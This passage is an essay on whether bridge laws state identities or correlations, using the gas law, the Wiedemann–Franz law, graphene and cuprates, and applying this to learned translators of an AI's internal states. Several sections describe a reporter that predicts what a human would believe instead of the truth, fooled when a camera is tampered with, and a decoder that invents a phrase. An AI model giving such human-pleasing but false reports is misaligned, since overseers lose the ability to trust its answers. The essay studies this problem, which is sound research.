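# Bridge laws read as identities or as correlations, and why learned translations of an AI's states fail outside the training distribution

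## What bridge laws are and why a question-answering AI needs them

A bridge law is a statement that links a term in one theory or vocabulary to a term in another. The textbook example links "temperature", a term from the science of heat, to the average kinetic energy of molecules, a term from mechanics. Philosophers of science have disagreed since the 1960s about what such a statement asserts. Some take it to mean that the two terms refer to the same thing, while others take it to make only the weaker claim that two different things occur together.

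The disagreement also matters to anyone who wants to ask an AI system questions. People ask in human terms, such as whether the door is locked or whether someone has tampered with the camera, but a neural network computes with long lists of numbers. Engineers decide how the network learns but not what it learns, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out, so its internal categories need not match any human word. Getting an answer from those numbers therefore requires something that links them to human terms.

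*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a diamond in a vault. An AI operates the vault's defences and chooses its actions by predicting what the camera will show afterwards. The owner wants to know where the diamond is, and thinks in terms of a few broad options: inside the vault, in a robber's pack, or out of the country. The AI's world model (the part of the system that represents how the world is and predicts what will happen) may instead record what is at every point (x, y, z) in space. The link between the two is easy to write down in this case. It consists of finding the diamond among the points and checking which of the owner's options covers that spot.

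Nobody knows how to write such a rule for a real network, so researchers train another model to find one. This second model takes in a model state, which is a pattern of internal values in the AI, such as the activations a neural network computes on one input. The learned mapping from model states to answers in human terms is a translator, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter. For example, in *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take in another model's activations and answer free-form questions about them. The oracles recovered information that fine-tuning had put into a model and that was not in the input text, even though they had not been trained on activations from fine-tuned models.

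Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a different method. One copy of the company's model Claude turns an activation into text, a second copy rebuilds the activation from that text alone, and training rewards an accurate rebuild. The text can still be wrong. In one case, the first copy attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a passage that did not contain it. Anyone can catch that mistake by reading the passage, but a false description of the model's reasoning is much harder to catch.

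### Nagel's model of reduction

The idea of a bridge law comes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961). Nagel argued that when scientists "reduce" one theory to another, they explain the first theory's laws by deriving them logically from the second. For example, physicists reduced the science of heat to the mechanics of molecules.

Some derivations of this kind need no bridge. Galileo's laws of falling bodies and Newton's mechanics use the same vocabulary of distance, time and motion. Heat is harder, because the basic assumptions of mechanics do not contain the word "temperature", and in a valid deduction no term can turn up in the conclusion unless it was already in the premises. Nagel knew of exceptions. From any statement p one may infer "p or q", where q contains whatever words one likes. But a trick of that sort would deliver the denial of a gas law as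 readily as the law itself. He therefore set two formal conditions:

- **Connectability.** For every term that the reducing theory lacks, there must be an added assumption that relates what the term signifies to something the reducing theory already describes.
- **Derivability.** With those assumptions in place, all the laws of the reduced theory must follow logically from the reducing theory.

Meeting the connectability condition does not guarantee derivability. An assumption may hold in only one direction, such as "whenever the molecules are in this exact arrangement, the temperature is 300 kelvin." This links the arrangement to the temperature, but we can't replace "300 kelvin" with a description of the arrangement, because countless other arrangements give the same temperature. Sticker (2026), in *The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation*, treats this many-to-one pattern as the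 normal case and argues that the link belongs to neither of the theories it joins. The vault has the same pattern, since many different coordinates count as "inside the vault".

Most real reductions also fall short of strict derivability. A falling body has constant acceleration under Galileo's law, but under Newton's theory its acceleration changes with distance from the Earth's centre, so Galileo's law follows only approximately from Newton's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* records that Nagel later accepted such approximations as part of his model.

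### The gas law, line by line

Nagel's own example was the law that relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. We treat the gas's N molecules, each of mass m, as tiny elastic balls that move at random in a box of volume V and affect one another only when they collide.

1. A molecule that meets a wall head-on at speed vₓ bounces back and gives the wall momentum 2mvₓ. In a time t, the molecules that hit an area A of the wall are those within a distance vₓt that are moving towards it, or ½(N/V)Avₓt of them. Multiply the two, divide by t to get the force and by A to get the pressure, and average over all the molecules: p = (N/V)m⟨vₓ²⟩.
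2. The molecules favour no direction, so the average squared speed along one axis is a third of the total: ⟨vₓ²⟩ = ⅓⟨v²⟩.
3. Write E for the mean kinetic energy per molecule, ½m⟨v²⟩. Then **pV = (2/3)NE**.
4. Add a premise: **(2/3)E = kT**, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant.
5. Substitute line 4 into line 3: **pV = NkT**, which is the gas law.

Lines 1 to 3 use mechanics and some assumptions about how the molecules move. The law in line 5 came from experiments with thermometers and pressure gauges. Line 4 is the bridge law, and without it the derivation stops at line 3. Boal (2001), in *Kinetic theory of gases*, derives line 3, then tells students that the result relating kinetic energy to temperature has to come from statistical mechanics. Using line 4 and the modern value of k, the average kinetic energy of a molecule in a gas at 300 kelvin is about 6.2 ×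 10⁻²¹ joules.

Temperature may not be the only term that needs a bridge law. Nagel assumed that it was, for simplicity, and thought that "pressure" means the same in both sciences. Frigg (2008), in *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, treats the step from momentum transfer to pressure in line 1 as something like a bridge law too, one that needs its own justification.

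Theo Kuipers (1982) observed that line 4 also lets us reverse the derivation and obtain line 3 from the gas law by substitution. An equation between two quantities is symmetric, so it cannot by itself show that molecules explain heat and not the other way around.

### Meaning, convention or fact

What sort of statement is line 4? Nagel saw three possibilities.

It might express a connection of meaning, as "a bachelor is an unmarried man" does. Nagel rejected this for temperature. People who say that the milk is at 10 °C understand what they mean, but most of them are not asserting anything about molecules. No standard account of kinetic theory establishes line 4 by analysing what the words mean, either.

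It might be a convention that physicists adopt by decision. The argument for this is that thermometers measure temperature but no instrument directly measures the mean energy of molecules, so the theory can't be compared with experiment until someone stipulates that temperature counts as a measure of that energy. In the *Kinetic Theory Lecture Notes* in The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, Einstein defined absolute temperature by the gas law, then derived the link by comparing the right-hand side of that law with that of the result from mechanics. Convention also enters through the unit. The definition of the kelvin on the *SI unit* page of the BIPM, the international bureau of weights and measures, fixes k at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. That decision settles how large a kelvin is, but it could not make temperature proportional to mean molecular energy if experiments showed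 otherwise.

Line 4 might instead state a fact. Physicists can work out the energy of the molecules from measurements of properties such as viscosity or heat flow, and then test whether it is proportional to the temperature on the thermometer. On this reading, line 4 is a hypothesis that could have turned out false.

Nagel thought that the choice between convention and fact depends on how one sets out the theory, and that his model did not need a general answer. He was firmer in holding that redefining a term does not remove the need for a factual claim. Suppose someone redefines "temperature" to mean the mean kinetic energy of molecules, so that line 4 becomes true by definition. The derivation then yields a sentence that looks like the gas law but means something else, because the original law was about what thermometers measure. To recover the original law, one has to add the factual claim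 that bodies with a given temperature in the old sense also have the matching temperature in the new sense.

A factual bridge law needs evidence beyond the law it helps to derive. Nagel wrote that line 4 would have looked like an assumption made up for the occasion if kinetic theory had yielded only the gas law. But the theory also yields van der Waals' law, which fits real gases better, and it ties the constant in the gas law to the number of molecules in a litre of gas. Physicists can calculate that number from thermal measurements, from the jittering of small particles in a fluid, or from the structure of crystals, and the values agree.

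The dispute between identity and correlation concerns bridge laws that state facts. On the identity reading, a bridge law's two terms refer to the same thing or the same property, where a property is a feature that a thing or situation can have or lack, such as being hotter than 300 kelvin. An identity can still be a discovery, since nobody could have learned that the morning star and the evening star are one planet by studying the two names. On the correlational reading, a bridge law means only that two distinct properties are found together.

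Nagel's 1961 wording allowed bridge laws to be either identities or correlations. He wrote that a factual link makes one state of affairs a sufficient condition, or a necessary and sufficient one, for another, and both an identity and a dependable correlation meet that description. By 1970 he explicitly allowed either. For the correlation reading, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* cites *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?* (Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann, 2010), which defends Nagel's model as the right analysis of reduction. For the identity reading, it cites Lawrence Sklar, among others, who held that a lawful correlation is not enough for a reduction. The gas-law derivation doesn't show which reading is right, because line 5 follows from lines 3 and 4 whatever makes line 4 true. Even for this stock example, philosophers dispute whether temperature really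 is mean kinetic energy.

### From molecules to model states

Christiano, in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, puts the AI version of the problem in symbols. A human world model has a set S of possible states of the world, probabilities P over those states, a set Ω of possible observations, and a function O that gives the observation each state would produce. Asked a question q after observing ω, an idealised human works out how likely each state is, given ω, and applies a function called Answer to the result:

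HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

The AI performs the same kind of inference with its own states S′, probabilities P′ and function O′. The person and the AI share only the observations, since both receive the same video. Answer works on probabilities over S, but the AI has probabilities over S′. The question contains a term, "diamond in the vault", that the AI's states may not contain. The translator has to fill this gap, which is the one Nagel found between mechanics and heat.

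Physicists can write down their bridge law and argue about what it asserts, but a translator consists of trained parameters, and nobody has formulated the statement they embody. Its answers may depend on the model states that represent what the human word refers to, or on something that merely accompanied those states in the training cases. Even when the activations contain the right information, a translator may be unable to turn it into the intended answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) draws this distinction for oracles.

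Two properties are coextensive when they are true of exactly the same cases, so whether they are coextensive depends on which cases one counts. A student might examine only gas samples that contain the same number of molecules and are at atmospheric pressure. By the gas law, the volume of these samples is proportional to their temperature. The student could adopt "temperature is volume times a constant" as a bridge law and never meet an exception, because in these samples being hotter than 300 kelvin and being larger than a certain volume are coextensive. They are not coextensive in all cases. If the student compresses one of the samples at 300 kelvin to half its volume, slowly enough for the heat to escape, its temperature stays at 300 kelvin, but the rule gives 150.

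A translator's training distribution is the range of cases, with their frequencies, from which its training examples come. For the vault, these must be cases in which people are sure what happened, because people have to supply the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two translators that would give identical answers throughout such a training set. One reads the diamond's position off the AI's world model, and the other predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ when a thief fools the camera, which is when the owner most needs a true one. Accuracy on the training examples therefore can't show which translator has been learned, or whether it will be right in an unfamiliar case.

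## Sklar's argument that a lawful correlation is not a reduction

Lawrence Sklar argued for the identity reading in *Types of Inter-Theoretic Reduction* (1967). Nagel had allowed bridge laws to be mere correlations. Sklar's reply, as the encyclopedia article *Reduction* reports it, was that even a very strong correlation won't do if it is only a correlation. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Suppose that a bridge law has the strongest form a correlation can take: something has property A if, and only if, it has property B. Suppose too that the link is lawlike, meaning that it holds because of how nature works. (If every coin in a drawer is silver, that may be an accident.)
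2. Some true, lawlike links of this form connect two theories where nobody would speak of a reduction.
3. So a true, lawlike, two-way link is not enough for a reduction.
4. Successful reductions have something more. In these cases, scientists have discovered that the things one theory describes are among the things the other describes.

One good example for step 2 is enough to establish step 3. Step 4 needs separate support, because even if a correlation is not enough for a reduction, something other than identity might be missing. Sklar supported step 4 with reductions that everyone accepts, and his main example was light.

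Maxwell's equations imply that electromagnetic waves cross empty space at 1/√(μ₀ε₀), where μ₀ and ε₀ are constants that physicists can obtain from experiments on currents and charges. This speed is about 3 × 10⁸ metres per second, the speed of light. Physicists concluded that light is an electromagnetic wave, rather than a separate wave that always travels with one and is only correlated with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Sklar: "Light waves are not correlated with electromagnetic waves, for they are electromagnetic waves."

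Light is only one kind of electromagnetic wave, along with others such as radio waves and X-rays. We can still say that a wave is a light wave if and only if it is an electromagnetic wave with a wavelength of roughly 400 to 700 nanometres. A correlation between two different things could have the same form, so the form of a bridge law can't show whether it states an identity. Only evidence can settle whether there are two things or one. Robert Causey later argued for a stronger claim, that correlations need an explanation and identities do not.

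The identity requirement is hard to meet in the case Nagel started from. In classical thermodynamics, the entropy of a system in a given state has one exact value, while in statistical mechanics it fluctuates. Paul Feyerabend argued in 1962 that terms with such different meanings can't be identified, and concluded that Nagel's kind of reduction fails. Kenneth Schaffner proposed correcting the older theory first, so that its entropy fluctuates too, and then linking the corrected terms to those of the newer theory. Sklar had allowed for something similar when he distinguished explaining a law from explaining it away. Newton's theory, for example, strictly contradicts Galileo's law of falling bodies but explains why the law works as well as it does. These replies weaken the requirement somewhat, since the identity may hold only for a revised version of the older theory, but they don't show that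 a correlation would be enough.

### The Wiedemann–Franz law

Sklar's example for step 2 was a law about metals. A metal's thermal conductivity, κ, measures how readily heat flows through it when one end is hotter than the other. Its electrical conductivity, σ, measures how readily charge flows when there is a voltage across it. In 1853 Gustav Wiedemann and Rudolph Franz showed that the ratio of the two was roughly the same in every metal they tested at a given temperature, as Chui (2023) recounts in *Researchers show an old law still holds for quirky quantum materials*. Ludvig Lorenz later found that the ratio grows in proportion to the absolute temperature T:

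κ/σ = LT.

The law is that the Lorenz number, L, has the same value in all metals. Its theoretical value, L₀, is (π²/3)(k/e)², or about 2.44 × 10⁻⁸ WΩ/K², where k is Boltzmann's constant and e is the charge of an electron.

The Wiedemann-Franz law meets both of Nagel's formal conditions. At 20 °C, a metal has a certain thermal conductivity if and only if it has the matching electrical conductivity, so we can substitute either term for the other. Impurities make copper a worse conductor of electricity, and the law then implies that they also make it a worse conductor of heat. Yet nobody says that this reduces the conduction of heat to the conduction of charge. The same substitution would just as easily reduce the conduction of charge to the conduction of heat. The two properties also concern different flows, since physicists define thermal conductivity by the heat that flows when there is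 no net flow of charge.

Copper shows how accurate the law is. The Copper Development Association's *Introduction to Copper* (2001) gives the resistivity of annealed copper as 1.72 × 10⁻⁸ ohm-metres, which makes σ about 5.814 × 10⁷ siemens per metre. At 20 °C, or 293 K, the prediction is

κ = L₀σT = (2.44 × 10⁻⁸)(5.814 × 10⁷)(293) ≈ 416 W/mK.

The measured value in the same table is 397, so the prediction is about 5% too high. Copper's resistivity rises by about 0.4% per kelvin, so the correct prediction at 300 K is still close to 415. Using T = 300 K (27 °C) with the resistivity for 20 °C wrongly gives 426. For aluminium, the table's figures give a prediction of 253 against a measured 230, an error of 10%.

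HyperPhysics' *Thermal Conductivity*, a teaching page, lists measured Lorenz numbers for eleven metals at 0 °C. The values, in units of 10⁻⁸ WΩ/K², range from 2.23 for copper to 3.04 for tungsten, with the other nine between 2.31 and 2.61. Real gases also obey the gas law only approximately, and philosophers on both sides accept that as a model case. A defender of Nagel therefore has little basis for objecting that errors of this size keep the Wiedemann–Franz law from being a true two-way link that step 2 can use. And no one would change their mind about heat and charge if the Wiedemann–Franz law turned out to be exact.

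### Why the two conductivities go together

The law was a correlation without an explanation for more than forty years, because physicists did not discover the electron until 1897. Some of the electrons in a metal move freely, and they carry both the charge and nearly all the heat. Treating them as a classical gas, like the molecules in Nagel's example, gives a ratio proportional to temperature but with the wrong constant, and quantum theory gives the right one.

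Pusep, Patricio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectroscopy of Heat Transport and Violation of the Wiedemann–Franz Law*, use formulas for the two conductivities that in an ordinary piece of metal simplify to

σ = ne²τ/m and κ = π²nk²Tτ/(3m).

Here n is the number of free electrons per unit volume, m is their mass, and τ is the average time before collisions randomise an electron's direction. Metals differ a good deal in n and τ, which is why some conduct so much better than others. But when we divide κ by σ, n, m and τ cancel, leaving (π²/3)(k/e)²T.

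The cancellation requires that free electrons carry the heat and that the same τ appear in both formulas, so collisions must limit the flow of charge and the flow of heat equally. Neither condition is stated in the law, and an electrical measurement does not show whether they hold.

### The law as a translator

Electrical conductivity is much easier to measure than thermal conductivity, so engineers sometimes measure the first and calculate the second, as the trade magazine Electronics Cooling describes. Their calculation is a simple translator that takes an electrical measurement and a temperature and outputs L₀σT as an answer to the question "How well does this conduct heat?" Someone who fitted it to copper, silver and gold and then tested it on zinc and tin would find errors of about 6% or less.

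Diamond has almost no free electrons, so vibrations of the crystal lattice carry its heat, as they do in other non-metals. If we assume a resistivity of 10¹¹ ohm-metres, which is low for diamond, the translator gives a thermal conductivity of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ W/mK at room temperature. The true value is between about 900 and 2,300 W/mK, depending on the type of diamond, which is at least twice that of copper.

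The Wiedemann–Franz law covers only the heat that electrons carry, so physicists don't count diamond as a violation. The translator's answer for diamond is still wrong, because the engineer asked about total heat conduction. Electrons carry nearly all the heat in ordinary metals, so tests on metals could not have shown whether the translator was tracking total heat conduction or only the electrons' share.

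The law itself can fail when electrons do carry the heat. Two electrons that collide with each other keep their total momentum, so the collision does not slow the flow of charge. They do exchange energy, however, and this scatters the flow of heat. Let τ be the average time between collisions that slow the charge, such as those with impurities, and let τₑₑ be the average time between collisions of electrons with one another. Then

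L/L₀ = 1/(1 + τ/τₑₑ).

In an ordinary metal, τ/τₑₑ is small and L stays close to L₀. In a very clean material, electrons may collide with one another nine times as often as with anything else, and L then falls to a tenth of L₀.

Pusep and colleagues looked for this effect in a narrow channel of gallium arsenide, a semiconductor. They heated electrons at one spot by running a current across the channel, then worked out the electron temperature at points along the channel from the spectrum of the light emitted there. Heat spread along the channel but the current did not, so they could obtain L from the temperature profile without interference from a flow of charge. L varied with temperature and differed strongly from L₀. The measurements fit the theory satisfactorily after they shifted the data by 4 to 7 K to account for the electrons being hotter than the sample.

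### Graphene near the Dirac point

Graphene is a single layer of carbon atoms. Adding electrons to it makes them the main carriers of charge, while removing electrons leaves "holes", vacancies that behave like positive charges. Electrons and holes balance at the Dirac point. In very clean graphene near this point, the carriers mostly collide with one another. Aniket Majumdar, a physicist at the Indian Institute of Science, told Science Chronicle (2025) that they "do not behave like individual particles but flow like a fluid".

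Majumdar, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Universality in quantum-critical flow of charge and heat in ultra-clean graphene*, measured how this fluid carries heat. They sealed graphene between layers of boron nitride and cut it into rectangles 1 to 2 micrometres long, with a gate voltage to set the density of carriers. The measurement had four steps:

1. They passed a current through the graphene, which heated its electrons. Electrons in graphene lose little heat to the lattice, so they became hotter than the crystal around them.
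2. They measured Johnson noise, the random voltage fluctuations that grow as electrons get hotter, and used it as a thermometer.
3. They fitted the rise in temperature to the equation for the diffusion of heat, with L as the only adjustable number. If the electrons stay cooler under the same electric field, heat must be escaping faster, so L must be larger.
4. They multiplied L by σ and T to get κ.

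Close to the Dirac point, at low temperatures, L was more than 200 times L₀. In one device it reached nearly 300 times L₀, and it varied by six orders of magnitude across the range of carrier densities. At a higher density, 10¹¹ carriers per square centimetre, the graphene conducted electricity better than at the Dirac point, but its thermal conductivity was far below what the law predicts.

At 110, 170 and 260 K the team also found that thermal conductivity fell as electrical conductivity rose, whereas the translator implies that the two rise together. An engineer who used the translator to find the gate voltage at which graphene conducts heat best would therefore pick one at which it conducts heat badly.

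A voltage pushes electrons and holes in opposite directions, so their collisions hold back the flow of charge. A temperature difference pushes both the same way, and because their collisions conserve momentum, they hardly hold back the flow of energy. Theory gives the Lorenz number of such a fluid as

L = (1/e²)[sn₀/(n² + n₀²)]²,

where n is now the density of carriers measured from the Dirac point, s is the entropy per unit area and n₀ is a density that depends on the temperature. The curve fits the data well. L is largest at n = 0, drops to a quarter of that at n = n₀, and to about a ten-thousandth at n = 10n₀. If the peak is 300 times L₀, L passes through L₀ when n is about 4n₀. Someone who happened to test the translator at that density would find that it was right, and a slightly different gate voltage would make it wrong again.

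The size of the effect is in some doubt. Pusep and colleagues point out that other sources of noise can add to the thermal noise, and that in the usual graphene experiments charge and heat flow along the same path. They also cite a proposal that a small energy gap at the Dirac point could make L look larger than it is, but Majumdar and colleagues found that such a gap could not explain their data. The violation itself is repeatable. Crossno, Shi and colleagues (2016) reported one in *Observation of the Dirac fluid and the breakdown of the Wiedemann-Franz law*, and *Electron viscosity and device-dependent variability in four-probe electrical transport in ultra-clean graphene* (2026) describes the same pattern in three devices. The gallium arsenide experiment did not rely on noise, but it tested only the effect of collisions between electrons, so it can't confirm the factor of 200.

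### Cuprates, where the ratio may survive

The results so far suggest that a correlation holds only where the mechanism behind it operates. The Wiedemann–Franz law works in copper because free electrons carry the heat and the same collisions limit the flow of both heat and charge. It fails in diamond, where the lattice carries the heat, and in graphene, where collisions affect charge and heat differently.

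Cuprates, a family of copper oxides that become superconductors at relatively high temperatures, complicate this. The usual derivation of the law treats each electron as a quasiparticle, a separate particle with slightly altered properties. Electrons in many cuprates interact too strongly for that, so there was reason to expect the law to fail. Wang, Ding and colleagues tested this expectation in *The Wiedemann-Franz law in doped Mott insulators without quasiparticles* (2022, published in *Science* in 2023). They simulated the Hubbard model, in which electrons hop between the points of a grid and the energy rises when two of them share a point.

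At high temperatures, L depended heavily on how many electrons the grid contained. As the simulated material cooled, L rose towards L₀ and roughly matched it at the lowest temperatures the method could reach, although there were still no well-defined quasiparticles. Changing the strength of the interaction made little difference. Wang and colleagues then split L into parts from the electrons' kinetic energy and from their interaction energy. In grids with close to one electron per point, the kinetic part grew on cooling while the interaction part fell and became negative, so the changes largely offset each other.

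Nobody knows whether this balance has a deeper cause. Wang and colleagues suggest that the same kind of collision, in which the lattice absorbs momentum, may limit both flows, which would restore one of the conditions that hold in copper. They also say that L might move away from L₀ again at even lower temperatures. Either way, the correlation can hold without its usual mechanism, because something else may sustain it.

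Experiments on real cuprates at room temperature have found ratios at least three times L₀. The simulation left out lattice vibrations, and Wang and colleagues infer that these carry much of the heat in the real materials. If so, L₀σT could roughly match the electrons' thermal conductivity and still be badly wrong for the whole material, as it is for diamond.

Ulaga, Mravlje and colleagues (2022), in *Thermal conductivity and heat diffusion in the two-dimensional Hubbard model*, studied the same model with a different numerical method and found that L differs from L₀. Their method becomes unreliable at low temperatures, so it can't rule out the approach to L₀ that Wang and colleagues saw there. The disagreement matters in practice because experiments measure the total flow of heat, and physicists usually use the Wiedemann–Franz law to estimate the electrons' share. Ulaga and colleagues note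 that some researchers put that share at about half for cuprates, while others put it at a very small part of the total. If L is not L₀ in these materials, estimates that rely on the law are wrong by an unknown amount, and they are hard to check because the electrons' heat is hard to separate from the lattice's.

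## Causey's test: correlations call for an explanation, identities do not

Lightning comes with thunder because an electrical discharge heats the air, which expands violently enough to make a shock wave. No mechanism links lightning to the discharge, because lightning is the discharge. Robert Causey, a philosopher of science at the University of Texas, turned this difference into a test for bridge laws. An identity does not call for a causal explanation, but a link between two distinct attributes does, such as the explanation of the Wiedemann–Franz law by free electrons.

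Causey wanted reductions that leave nothing unexplained about how the two theories are connected. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* raises the difficulty he had in mind by asking in what sense one theory has reduced another if the derivation needs bridge laws that don't belong to the reducing theory. If (2/3)E = kT states a correlation, physicists have explained the gas law using a further law that mechanics leaves unexplained, whereas if it states an identity, there is no further law to explain.

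### Four theses about microreduction

Causey wrote about microreduction, in which scientists explain a theory about wholes by a theory about their parts. For example, a chemist explains why salt crystals are brittle by describing how sodium and chloride ions attract and repel one another in a lattice. In *Unity of Science*, Causey (1977) argued that microreductions are the only satisfactory way to unify theories. The programme was to reduce each level's theories in turn until only the theory of the lowest level remained.

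McCauley (1981), in *Hypothetical Identities and Ontological Economizing*, condenses Causey's position into four theses:

1. A successful microreduction needs identities as its linking statements.
2. These identities have no causal explanation.
3. They still need empirical support, because they are claims about the world that could have turned out false.
4. That support comes from the success of the reduction as a whole.

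Theses 2 and 3 are compatible because a "why" question can be a request for a cause or for evidence. Nothing causes lightning to be an electrical discharge, but someone who asks why it is one may want reasons to believe it, and there is plenty of evidence to give them. In 1752, for instance, experimenters in France followed a proposal of Benjamin Franklin's and drew sparks from an iron rod during a thunderstorm.

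Sklar accepted only identities between things, such as "lightning is an electrical discharge", as bridge laws in the reduction of theories that remain in use. Sheykh Rezaee (2007), in *Intertheoretic Reduction*, objects that this would exclude Nagel's own example, "temperature is mean kinetic energy", because temperature is an attribute, or property. Sklar himself had argued that a model of reduction should fit the cases scientists already regard as reductions. Causey (1977), in *Microreductions*, held that all linking statements must be identities, some between things and some between attributes.

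Identities of attributes are harder to establish. If everything that is water is H₂O and everything that is H₂O is water, many philosophers conclude that these are one kind of thing. The same reasoning doesn't work for attributes. Even if every animal with a heart had kidneys and vice versa, having a heart would still be a different attribute from having kidneys. Causey meant his test to distinguish identical attributes from attributes that merely occur together, which a list of cases can't do.

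### The test, applied to light

In a 1972 paper, Causey considered a case where scientists have good evidence for "A if and only if B", where A and B are attributes. The statement is then at least a correlation. He claimed that it is an identity if and only if it needs no explanation, and he later clarified that he meant causal explanation.

By Causey's test, the link between light and electromagnetic waves is an identity. If light were a separate wave that always travelled with an electromagnetic one, something would have to keep them together. One wave might produce the other, or a common source might produce both and send them out at the same speed. Physicists know of no such process and don't search for one.

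Sklar later gave a reason, which Sheykh Rezaee quotes, for thinking that there is no second wave, and not just that physicists had stopped being curious. Suppose that a black plate lying in the sun absorbs 1,000 joules. Electromagnetic theory already attributes all 1,000 joules to the electromagnetic wave. If light were another wave with energy of its own, the plate would have to absorb more than that, and it doesn't. If the light wave had no energy, sunlight would not be what warms the plate, and we would have to say that the light wave has no momentum either.

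Sklar's general rule, drawn from such cases, is to treat two things as identical unless something prevents it, such as one having a feature that the other could not have. The rule gives scientists positive evidence to look for, which Causey's test alone does not.

Causey also proposed a more precise check, the substitution principle. If A and B are the same attribute, replacing the term A with B throughout an explanation must leave it just as good. "Blood circulates in this animal because it has a heart" is a reasonable start on an explanation, but "blood circulates in this animal because it has kidneys" is not, so having a heart and having kidneys are different attributes. Causey offered this only as a necessary condition for identity, since some correlations could pass by luck.

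Berent Enç (1976) replied that even identical attributes can fail the check. An object's weight is the gravitational force that the Earth exerts on it. We can explain some facts about its weight by mentioning this force, but it would be odd to explain facts about the force by mentioning the weight. A defender of Causey can answer that both explanations cite the same causes, but "gravitational force" gives the listener more information than "weight" does. Clifford Hooker (1981) also rejected Enç's argument. He proposed that two properties are identical if and only if they play the same role in theory, once scientists have clarified the theories. This is close to Causey's principle, but nobody can apply it until that clarification is finished.

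### Is the test trivial, false or circular?

Ager, Aronson and Weingard (1974) argued that Causey's test is either trivial or false. The test would be false if it used "explain" in a broad sense, because people often explain identities in that sense, as when a teacher explains how chemists found out that water is H₂O. In his 1976 reply, Causey restricted the test to causal explanation. McCauley notes that the critics accepted that this avoids the charge of falsity, which leaves the charge of triviality.

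Half of the test does look trivial, since nothing could cause lightning to accompany itself and an identity therefore needs no causal explanation. The other half is a much stronger claim, that a link between two distinct attributes always requires a causal explanation. This half supports Causey's reply that the test is more than trivially true, but it is open to doubt. Sheykh Rezaee points out that every theory has basic laws that nobody can explain by deeper ones. If a basic law linked two distinct attributes in both directions, there would be no explanation to find, and the test would seem to classify the law as an identity. Causey could answer that such a link requires an explanation even though it has none, but he would then need another way to decide which unexplained links require one.

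The charge of circularity concerns theses 1 and 4. A physicist assumes that temperature is mean kinetic energy, uses the assumption to derive the gas law, and then cites the derivation as evidence for the assumption. Ager and colleagues held that a theory can't be used to support an identity that has been added to it. They also pointed out that the gas law was already well established, so deriving it was a weak test of the bridge law, which nobody could test directly.

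McCauley thinks they partly misread Causey, who offered the test as a way to tell identities from correlations, not as evidence that a given identity is true. Scientists often support a hypothesis by what it explains together with other theories, and this isn't circular if the hypothesis also leads to results that nobody built into it. Nagel had already asked for such results, and van der Waals' law is one. But these laws follow whether the bridge law is read as an identity or as a correlation, so deriving them supports the link without showing which kind it is. Sklar's argument from energy does better for light, because a second wave would change how much energy the plate absorbs.

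### No one can finish looking for an explanation

As a science develops, its researchers explain many of the links between its terms and those of another science. In 1977, Causey advised scientists that it is natural to suppose the links they still cannot explain are the identities.

McCauley objects that nobody can conclusively confirm that a link needs no explanation. Scientists regularly explain what their predecessors considered inexplicable. A physicist who followed Causey's advice in 1890, when nobody could yet explain the Wiedemann–Franz law, might have concluded that conducting heat and conducting charge were the same attribute.

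McCauley cites two places in Causey's 1977 book where Causey accepts that there can be no positively reliable criterion for identities. The test can therefore only rule identities out. A causal explanation of why A and B go together shows that they are distinct, but if no one has found an explanation, the link may be an identity, a basic law, or a correlation whose mechanism is still unknown.

According to McCauley, the advice also gets the usual order of events wrong. Scientists often propose an identity early, before they have tried and failed to explain the correlation, because it gives them new things to investigate. The history of light fits this account. Maxwell proposed in the 1860s that light was an electromagnetic disturbance, and Heinrich Hertz did not produce and detect radio waves until the late 1880s. Such an identity is a hypothesis, to be judged by how much it helps to explain.

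McCauley adds that causal theories matter even though identities have no causes. To decide whether A is B, researchers compare A's causes and effects with what they know about B from the other theory. They rarely compare every attribute, since matching the few that matter to their explanation is usually enough.

### Pain and C-fibres

The example philosophers discuss most is the link between pain and the firing of C-fibres, thin nerve fibres that carry signals from the skin and other organs. Other fibres carry pain signals too, and some C-fibres respond to warmth or itching, but philosophers use "C-fibres firing" as a stand-in for whatever nervous activity goes with pain.

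Suppose neuroscientists had established that a person is in pain if and only if the person's C-fibres are firing. Someone who thinks pain is the firing of C-fibres will say this needs no causal explanation. Someone who thinks pain is a further effect of the firing will want to know how the firing produces it, and why it produces pain and not an itch. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), David Chalmers defended a third view, that basic laws connect physical processes with experience. People holding any of these views could accept every observation the neuroscientists have made. Causey's test doesn't settle their dispute, because each of them has to decide whether pain and the firing are two things before deciding whether the link needs explaining.

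Sklar's energy argument has a rough counterpart for pain. Suppose a man holds his burned hand under cold water. If activity in his nerves is enough to move his arm, and his pain is something in addition to that activity, then either the movement has two complete causes or the pain plays no part in causing it. Identifying the pain with the activity avoids both results. But the argument is weaker for pain than for light, because we can measure how many joules a plate absorbs but have no comparable way to count the causes of an arm movement.

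Jaegwon Kim, a philosopher of mind, at first saw little benefit in identities. In a 1966 paper, he argued that the only part of an identity we can test is the correlation it implies. He held that moving from "pain goes with C-fibres firing" to "pain is C-fibres firing" makes the correlation "non-explainable" rather than explaining it. He also did not think the move simplifies the theory very much, because "pain" and "C-fibres firing" still have different meanings and the theory has as many basic concepts as before.

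In *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), Kim later made a complaint that counts against reading bridge laws as correlations. In a Nagelian reduction of pain, neuroscientists could add the premise "pain if and only if C-fibres fire" to the laws of nerve activity and derive laws about pain. But people wanted to understand why pain goes with that activity, and the derivation assumes this connection without explaining it. Even philosophers who deny that the mind is physical could accept the premise and the derivation and still consistently deny that anyone has reduced the mind, so the derivation leaves the main question unanswered.

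David Lewis had already suggested how a bridge law could be a conclusion instead of an added premise, as *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction* (2020) describes. Applied to pain, his argument is:

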